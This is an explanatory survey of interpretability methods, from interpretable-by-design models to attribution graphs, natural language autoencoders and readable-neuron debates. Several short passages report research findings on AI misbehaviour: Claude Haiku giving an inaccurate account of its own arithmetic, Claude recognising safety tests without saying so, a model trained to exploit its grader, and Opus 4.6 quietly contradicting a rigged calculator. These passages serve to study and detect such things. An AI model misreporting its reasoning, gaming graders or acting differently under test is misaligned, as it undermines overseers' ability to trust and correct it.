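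A model trained to imitate another can also match its predictions for the wrong reasons. Suppose a model predicts whether people will be arrested again from their age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A second model could imitate it well by using race. A defendant would then be told that race was the reason for the prediction, even though the original model didn't use it. Rudin also shows heatmaps for a photograph of a husky in which the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the evidence for "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

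Rudin calls it a myth that simpler models are less accurate than opaque ones, at least for data whose input features already mean something. People accept opaque models because they believe this. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use, needs more than 130 pieces of information to predict whether someone will be arrested again. A model with three rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. Rudin also argues that if many different models fit a dataset about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple enough to understand, but concedes that finding it can take a lot of computing and expertise.

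Rudin recommends networks that classify images by comparing them with parts of training photographs. One such network stores these parts as prototypes, such as the head, throat and feathers of a clay-coloured sparrow. It measures how similar parts of a new photograph are to the prototypes, and the weighted sum of the similarities determines its answer. The explanation consists of the prototypes and similarity scores that the network used to reach that answer. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from.

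The argument is strongest for tables of meaningful data, which supply many of its examples. The bird experiments support it less, because the concept bottlenecks lost accuracy, and lost far more when the list of concepts was short. Achtibat and colleagues add that interpretable networks need special designs, labels or training, and don't help explain the ordinary networks already in use. The claim that an explanation must be unfaithful also applies mainly to imitations of a whole model. Wong and colleagues' sums are exact for the last layer, even though the sum for one photograph couldn't replace the network.

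People can also misinterpret a network that was designed to be interpretable. The digit network had two clearly named concepts, but neither name described what the network was using. The prototype network learns its own measure of similarity, so it might match two sparrows' heads because of the lighting, while a person assumes it matched them because of the markings.

### When the label is wrong

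This problem affects every method that combines scores with labels. Suppose a feature contributes 6 points and its picture suggests a red patch, but the feature responds to tree bark. The explanation "six points for the red patch" is then false, even though the 6 is correct. A better attribution method would not help, because the scores don't depend on the labels.

Channel 361 responds to watermarks on photographs of safes, but also to a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. Someone who had named it "watermark" would take the explanation of a correctly identified puma as proof of a fault, and might remove the channel and make the network worse at recognising pumas. Choosing separate example photographs for each class, as CRP can do, makes this mistake less likely. But somebody still has to decide what the examples have in common, and Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that their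 names for the flicker's channels were subjective.

Concept bottlenecks have the same problem, even though their concepts are named from the start. To clean up the bird labels, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels. If most crows in the data had black wings, all crows were labeled as having them, even those whose wings weren't visible. A unit called "black wings" could therefore learn to respond to anything that suggests a crow.

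Researchers can test a feature's name by changing the image. In one of Wong and colleagues' experiments, participants decided that a feature supporting the class "ballplayer" responded to chain-link fences. When the researchers added a fence to a photograph of something else, the sparse network changed its answer to "ballplayer". Similarly, someone could recolour the flicker's red stripe and red tail feathers and run the network again. If channel 10 stayed just as active, "red spot" would be the wrong name for it.

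## How are a language model's individual answers traced to its internal features?

Researchers can explain a language model's answer much as they explain the northern flicker's label, but the model's neurons are often polysemantic, so they first have to find better units. They also have to trace the steps between the prompt and the answer, because the answer may depend on facts that aren't in the prompt.

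A language model splits its prompt into tokens and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each one. Each layer reads from this list and adds its output to it. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each token separately, using neurons much like those in the digit network. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

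### Replacing neurons with features

One way to find such units is a sparse autoencoder. A simple version takes a token's activations $x$ at one point in the network and computes

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\, x), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\, a$$

Each entry of $a$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$, written $d_i$, is that feature's direction. Training adjusts both matrices to minimise

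$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ accurate, and the second keeps most features at zero. Researchers don't choose the features in advance. They name each feature after training by reading texts that activate it and checking which next tokens it makes more likely.

A sparse autoencoder describes what the activations contain, but not how the MLP neurons computed them. A transcoder imitates the MLP layer itself, using sparse features to predict the layer's output from its input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version called a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

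$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the imitation of that layer's MLP output, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on each token on average.

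Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to many layers, make the explanations shorter. When a model completed an analogy about capitals, ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version reduced this path to features in the first layer. But the shorter path can hide real steps. In the longer one, features for Copenhagen and Denmark kept reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer version doesn't show.

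### Building a graph for one prompt

Replacing the MLP neurons with the transcoder's features gives a "replacement model". When Ameisen and colleagues compared one with the original 18-layer research model, the two agreed on the most likely next token in 50 per cent of cases. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The result doesn't apply to Haiku, whose transcoder had a higher reconstruction error (21.7 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for the research model).

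To explain a particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model for that prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the factors that rescale the residual stream. They hold both fixed in the replacement model and add "error nodes", which supply the difference between each MLP layer's real output and the transcoder's imitation.

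The corrected model reproduces the original's output exactly because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss. As with Golden's frozen matrices, the match is unsurprising. It doesn't show that the features perform the same computation as the neurons.

With these parts frozen, each feature has a linear effect on the next. An attribution graph draws this effect as an edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$, with the strength

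$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between the two. This is how the two-unit network's first hidden unit came to contribute 10 to the output: it had an activation of 2 and a weight of 5. The edges leading into a feature add up to its value before the threshold.

The part of $w_{s \to t}$ that passes straight along the residual stream depends only on the transcoder's weights, so it is the same for every prompt. The part that passes through attention also depends on the prompt's attention patterns.

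The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. A program therefore removes the nodes that have little influence on the output, which typically leaves about a tenth of them and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph explained. Researchers then group features with similar roles by hand. For one prompt, they treated three features for the word "digital" as one because only its first letter, D, mattered.

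### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Haiku the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it output "Austin". The model could have worked out that the state is Texas and then recalled the capital, or it could have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin.

The graph contained both routes. Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", while features for "capital" activated a group that makes the model name a capital. Together, the "Texas" features and this group activated features that favour the word "Austin". The graph also had direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin".

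Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model gave other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model no longer answered with a capital.

Next, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

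This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step, especially because Lindsey and colleagues had named and grouped the features before measuring the effects. The change in the answer is more convincing than the changes in other features, some of which follow automatically from the way the researchers intervene. But the swap doesn't show how much the direct route normally contributes. The researchers also had to push features well below zero in many cases to change an answer, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

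A graph can show a reason that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In another example, the prompt described a pregnant patient with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt hadn't named. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem. Features for such problems had also been active before the suppression. This was a textbook case, and the graph for a less clear-cut patient was harder to interpret.

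### A sum the model explained incorrectly

Haiku correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

The graph showed a different method, in which two routes combined to give 95. One route estimated the size of the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other worked out the last digit, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. When researchers suppressed the last-digit features, the estimate of the sum's size stayed mostly intact, so the two routes were largely separate.

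The graph leaves out part of the computation, so it can't rule out that the model did some carrying. But the method the researchers found and tested isn't the one Haiku described. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations and learned to add through a separate process.

The last-digit feature was also active in texts with no written sums. In one, the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995, 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Someone who had labelled the feature from this citation alone might have thought it represented journals.

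Researchers can also use graphs to check a model's account of its reasoning. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a problem that required the square root of 0.64, where features for the intermediate step matched the model's written reasoning. On a harder problem with a cosine, the researchers found no sign of the calculation described in the model's answer. When the prompt included a suggested answer, the model worked backwards from it to find steps leading to it.

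### When a graph doesn't explain the answer

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even their graphs show only a small fraction of what the model did. Interpreting a graph took a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

One of the main causes of failure is frozen attention, meaning that the graph treats the model's attention pattern as fixed and doesn't show how it was computed. In one example, the model was asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, and correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that responds to text following "(B)", but didn't show why the model chose that option over the others, because the choice depended on which tokens the model attended to.

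Error nodes can also hide why a model gave an answer. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a request with scrambled spelling, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what led to the refusal.

A graph normally shows only active features, but an inactive one can matter, as it did for the credit applicant whose first unit was off. Haiku has features, active by default, that make it say it can't answer. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan's, suppresses them. To explain why the model answered a question about Jordan, a researcher needs to know which features the name turned off. Lindsey and colleagues found these features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

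A graph's edges are predictions about the original model, even when the graph looks clear. Ameisen and colleagues tested these predictions on 20 prompts by switching off features and measuring the effect on later ones. The strength of influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect. This is fairly good, but the predictions became much worse over many layers, which is a problem for long chains of reasoning.

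Other researchers can now check the method on open-weight models, using a public version that Anthropic announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath present replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations.

### Why the fixed weights are hard to use

Building a new graph for every prompt takes a lot of work, so a single map of how features affect each other would be very useful. The transcoder's weights seem to provide one. If $d_s^{\ell}$ is the direction in which feature $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction from which feature $t$ reads, the fixed weight between them is

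$$V_{st} = \Big( \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\ell} \Big) \cdot e_t$$

The sum covers every layer from $s$'s layer up to, but not including, $t$'s. This is the part of $w_{s \to t}$ that doesn't depend on the prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest fixed weights made no sense. For instance, a feature that makes the model name a game had strong connections to features with no clear link to games. They attribute this to interference. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their directions must overlap. On a flat sheet of paper, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, and a third must overlap with at least one of them. The overlap gives two features a non-zero weight between them even if they are never active together, in which case the weight has no effect.

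One study examined the weights of 1,000 features from a research model, using about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together in the sample. This shows that a weight's size is a poor guide to whether it matters. Some of these pairs might be active together on rarer text, so some of the weights between them may still be useful.

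A graph for one prompt avoids most of this problem, because an inactive source feature has an edge of zero however large its weight. To get a similar benefit across all prompts, Ameisen and colleagues adjusted each weight according to how often, and how strongly, the two features are active together:

$$V_{st}^{\text{adjusted}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

The averages come from running the model on a large collection of text. If the features are never active together, the adjusted weight is zero. For the game feature, the adjustment removed many of the unrelated connections.

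The adjustment can rank a tiny weight near the top of the list if the features it connects are often active together, so the result may depend more on the text than on the network. It also hides inhibition. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so the adjustment removes a very important connection.

Restricting the map to one subject worked better. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on addition problems, most connections made sense. For example, features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both led to features for numbers ending in 5. This map still required data, because the researchers had to run the model on 10,000 sums to find which features were active.

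### Can the strongest weights be trusted?

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about fixed weights. They suggest that a feature's connection is likely to be meaningful if its weight is far larger than the feature's other weights. Their main example is a feature in Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, that responds to the word "all". They compared its strongest fixed weights with an attribution graph for the prompt "The team completed all". Two strong connections from earlier features appeared in both.

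This example covers one feature on one prompt, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the connections appear in every context. Weights can also be misleading. The tokens with the strongest direct weights to this feature were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but none of them activated it.

Their method, WeightLens, therefore includes a check. It uses unusually large weights to list tokens that might activate a feature, runs each one through the model on its own, and keeps those that activate the feature. This needs much less data than the adjustment by Ameisen and colleagues, but it still requires running the model.

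WeightLens produced confirmed descriptions for 58.8 per cent of the features in GPT-2, 32.7 per cent in Gemma and 25.4 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B. These descriptions were about as good overall as those based on the texts that most strongly activate a feature, but they more often missed some of what the feature responds to.

Most of the features that could be described from the weights respond to particular words in any context. Features that depend on context are harder to describe. For example, one feature in Gemma responds to computer code for drawing plots, and has a strong connection from an earlier feature for words such as "plots". But the word "plots" on its own doesn't activate the code feature. The weights don't show whether the connection matters inside a piece of code or is interference. Strong weights are a good place to start looking, particularly for features tied to single words,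 but they don't replace a graph of the prompt.

### Turning activations into text

Attribution graphs and lists of features both need a trained person to interpret them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that produces text instead. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the language model, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser receives the activations for one token at one layer and writes a short description of them. The reconstructor then tries to recover the activations from the description alone.

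If $h$ is the original activations, $z$ the description and $AR(z)$ the reconstruction, training minimises the average error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)} \Big[ \lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2 \Big]$$

where $AV(\cdot \mid h)$ is the verbaliser's distribution over possible descriptions. The reconstructor learns by comparing its output with the correct activations. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions and training favours those that lead to better reconstructions. The finished systems accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

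The objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In some early experiments they became garbled while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries in which another model guessed what a language model would be processing at that point. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the finished descriptions and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

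The descriptions have helped researchers find faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, and there they found prompts that had been translated into English but whose replies were still in the original language.

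Researchers can also test a description by editing it. Before Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, descriptions of its activations mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the descriptions, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in activations, and applied that change to the model. The line then ended in "mouse" or "house", but the method worked only about half the time.

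Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude recognised safety and ability tests without saying so. On a test of destructive behaviour in coding, the descriptions indicated such recognition in 16 per cent of cases, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26 per cent on a benchmark of programming problems and under 1 per cent in ordinary use. The researchers counted a transcript if any of 50 sampled descriptions mentioned testing, so these percentages don't measure how strongly the model represented a conversation as a test. They are more useful for comparisons, and they fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

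In another experiment, an automated auditor investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers. Without access to the training data, the auditor identified this motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with an NLA, and in under 3 per cent with other tools. The choice of layer also mattered, since an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned some of the model's odd habits but not the motive behind them.

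### Details that the verbaliser invents

A description may contain false statements. One included the false claim that the prompt for the rabbit couplet contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. Broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true.

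Reconstruction detects only some of these errors. Removing a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims. A false detail can still help if it is close to the truth, as when a description names the wrong historical Korean document but still gives the reconstructor the correct topic, Korean history.

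Readers can check the verbaliser's claims about the prompt against the prompt itself, but they have no comparable way to check its claims about what the model was doing. Because the verbaliser is also a capable language model, it may add plausible details that the activations don't contain, as a strong prior over inputs can in feature visualisation.

Running an NLA on every token of a long transcript is also impractical, because it generates about 500 tokens for each set of activations. Researchers are improving simpler tools too. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe one that reads out concepts with a single linear calculation at each layer.

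An NLA describes what the activations contain at one point. It doesn't show how the model computed them or whether they affected the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sometimes follow it with an attribution graph. In one case, they gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator, but the descriptions at the point where it reported the answer also referred to deception.

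An attribution graph supported the first part. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the question, and they outweighed the feature for the calculator's result. The references to deception did not appear on the tokens before the answer, so the researchers took them as a sign that the model had detected the conflict. The graph explained where 491 came from, but it did not test that interpretation.

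## Could readable weights and neurons make separate explanations unnecessary?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs because a network's own neurons seemed too muddled to study directly. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI start-up Goodfire, helped spread that view but has now rejected it. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that people can understand most neurons as they are. If he is right, researchers could label every neuron once, and perhaps nobody would need a separate explanation of each output.

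### Did researchers misread the neurons?

*Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-wrote, described a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

*Zoom In* also described a circuit that seemed to show superposition. A car feature fed into several dog neurons, and the researchers thought the network was storing "car" in that combination for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses the combination. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

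Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, which he blames on flaws in the network's design. He added improvements that later designers had introduced to help deep layers learn, but kept the network's size and training data the same. In the retrained network, 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

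He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had a neuron for each kind. If a network starts packing unrelated things together when it runs out of neurons, the smallest versions should have been the most confusing.

That is a fair test of superposition, and the result counts against it. But the repaired network shows only that an image classifier can be readable, not that the ones already in use are. "Easy to interpret" may also be a lower standard than the one Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used in their experiments, where people had to predict which photograph would activate a unit more.

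Cammarata thinks most of the remaining confusion comes from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron learns one thing and then extends to related things. For example, one neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy". It later began responding to "diy" as well, and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", in which the letters "i" and "y" are not adjacent. Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it had two unrelated functions.

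Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, have one main job. (A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is a pole.) About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

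Cammarata warns against taking the 90 per cent too literally, because it depends on how many weak activations the researcher counts and on what qualifies as one job. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The idea of recursive generalisation also makes it easy to be generous about what counts as one job. If "iy" and "do it yourself" can belong together, an inventive person could connect almost any two things. Watching a neuron grow during training, as Cammarata did with some, is a good safeguard because he could see the connection form instead of guessing at it.

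### Measuring a language model's neurons

A companion paper offers more systematic evidence. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLP networks, or "experts". If $x$ is what a neuron reads from the residual stream, its activation is

$$a_j(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x)$$

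and it adds $a_j(x)\,w_j$ back to the stream. Training fixes the vectors $g_j$, $u_j$ and $w_j$. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU and acts as a gate, while the second factor can be positive or negative, which is why the neuron has two poles.

Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero each time the model ran. The model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, rose by only 2.9 per cent. They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and sorted these connections into "modes", each with its own function. Most neurons had a single mode or one far more important than the rest, though some were polysemantic.

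Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and Tigges and colleagues tested whether a second model could use the descriptions to distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text. It was right 95 per cent of the time. This test is fairly easy, since a story about the Titanic looks nothing like most random text, and it would have been harder if it had used stories about other ships instead.

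In a more demanding test, a model had to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulation repaired 73 per cent as much of the damage from removing the neuron as a perfect simulation could have. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These results concern strong activations, so they may share a weakness of the experiments with photographs, where people learned little about a unit beyond what activates it most strongly. Tigges and colleagues respond that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so a description that fails in between may not miss much.

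Researchers outside Goodfire have found similar results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its contribution is the same in both cases, although the prompts alone make it look polysemantic. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

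This distinction may explain some of the evidence on the other side. *DUNE* (2026) describes three neurons in the language model Gemma 3 270M that respond to mixed kinds of text. One responds to code for styling web pages and to conversational prose, and another to passages about chemistry, biology and software. Splitting each neuron into subunits produced clearer patterns. But these findings are about what activates the neurons, and don't show whether each neuron contributes one thing or several. The model is also less than a hundredth the size of Qwen3-32B.

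### Larger models use more neurons per token

The 92.2 per cent figure comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group writing as inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models. They allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the total number of neurons grows much faster than the share falls, so the number needed for each token goes up.

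| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The group also found that Tigges and colleagues had not tested one part of their model, an expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under the original rule, or 12 per cent if the rule ranks all the neurons together. Both figures are higher than the original 7.8 per cent, but still small.

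This affects how useful readable neurons are for explaining an output. In the largest Gemma model, a full list of the neurons needed for one token would have 286,000 entries, too many for anyone to read even if every entry had a perfect label. None of this contradicts the claim that single neurons are readable, and the group had not yet published its own test of Cammarata's 90 per cent figure.

### Small groups that carry a prediction

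Fewer neurons may be enough if the aim is to explain one aspect of a prediction. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly work together. They ran ten million prompts through the model and gave each neuron $j$ a score of

$$s_j = \left| a_j \, \frac{\partial}{\partial a_j} \log p_t \right|$$

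where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation on the prompt and $p_t$ is the probability of the model's most likely next token, $t$. They linked neurons that scored highly on the same prompts more often than chance would predict, and used a standard algorithm to divide the resulting network into "communities".

They then tested each community on new prompts. A community is necessary if removing it greatly changes the model's prediction. It is sufficient if the model keeps its prediction when they remove the other MLP neurons in the same layers, except for a few that are important on a large share of all prompts.

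One community of six neurons in six layers makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested it on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". Removing the six neurons changed the probability of the model's preferred word by 0.42 on average. Keeping those six and four of the generally important neurons, but removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, changed it by only 0.08.

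Other communities handle plurals, closing brackets, copying a name from earlier in the text, and arithmetic. The model predicts "are" after "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there", but it predicts "is" without one community of nine neurons.

Communities of up to 128 neurons explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3 per cent of new prompts, and the contributions of twelve or more layers on 3.3 per cent. They therefore explained only a minority of predictions, and those only partly. Shilov and colleagues suggest that their search missed some communities, and that some of the other predictions may depend on computations that no small group of neurons carries out.

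### Making the weights readable

Readable neurons would not necessarily make the weights between them readable. The fixed weight from neuron $i$ to the gate of a later neuron $j$ is $w_i \cdot g_j$, and everything neuron $i$ writes passes through the crowded residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects overlap in the stream but not in the neurons. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points out that interference like that between transcoder features would remain even if every part were perfectly understood.

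OpenAI's researchers tried to avoid the problem by training models in which almost all the weights are zero. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares circuits in these models with a 2022 circuit that explained one simple behaviour of an ordinary language model. The older circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLP layers. In the sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviours of similar complexity, and a person can often understand a whole circuit in a day. Gao acknowledges that neurons chosen at random from the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the isolated circuits.

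Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested the weights one at a time. They removed a weight, found the tokens whose predictions changed most, and asked a language model for a short rule describing when the weight matters. To test a rule $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where $f$ applies, giving an error of $CE_f$, and then everywhere except where it doesn't, giving $CE_{\neg f}$. If $CE_0$ is the normal error and $\Delta CE$ is the increase from removing the weight completely, then

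$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{CE_f - CE_0}{\Delta CE}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{CE_{\neg f} - CE_0}{\Delta CE}$$

Suppose that removing a weight adds 10 units of error. If restoring it only where the rule applies cuts the error by 8, recovery is 0.8. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply cuts the error by 1, the inverse is 0.1. The rule's score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, so here it is 0.8. The pass mark was 0.75. A rule also had to apply to no more than half of the tokens, because a rule that always applies would get a perfect recovery while explaining nothing.

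| Model | Non-zero weights that passed on new text | Passed reliably over ten samples of text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model, trained on the same stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps. The weights with the largest effects did best, and about a quarter of them passed the strict test. But even in the best model, 85 per cent of the non-zero weights had no reliable short description, and in the ordinary model almost none had one. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

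Parameter decomposition tries to find readable weights in a model that already exists. One version writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

and trains the parts so that the model needs only a few of them on any one input. A part might then correspond to a recognisable function even if none of the original weights does. Linsefors cites a recent decomposition that found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that neurons hold many overlapping functions. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim raise the worry that such parts may reflect the goals of the decomposition rather than the model's own computation.

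Comparing two sets of weights can be easier than reading one. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of models that had received extra training with those of the original versions. They built auditing methods that use the weights to find behaviour added by the extra training, such as a hidden trigger. They also used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. This result is useful because the method needs no labelled examples, but someone who only wants to catch harmful text would still train the classifier.

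### Does a label predict anything new?

Cammarata's essay drew strong objections as well as praise. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay amounted to little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who led the CoinRun study, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

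The companion paper, which came out a few weeks later, partly answers Potts because it tests descriptions instead of only offering them. Hilton's objection is harder to answer. A catalogue could describe 90 per cent of the neurons correctly and still explain very little of what the model does, just as a dictionary can define every word in a novel without giving the plot. In CoinRun, a correct label for the coin feature did not reveal that agents would ignore the coin if someone moved it.

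*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), an essay by the LessWrong contributor testingthewaters, makes a similar point about language models. People want to understand these models largely because they sometimes behave badly in situations nobody expected, so the labels need to help there as well as on familiar text. The essay proposes testing the labels on nonsense, on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and on attempts to get around its safety training. It also suggests that an explanation of what the model will do should be more informative than reading the prompt.

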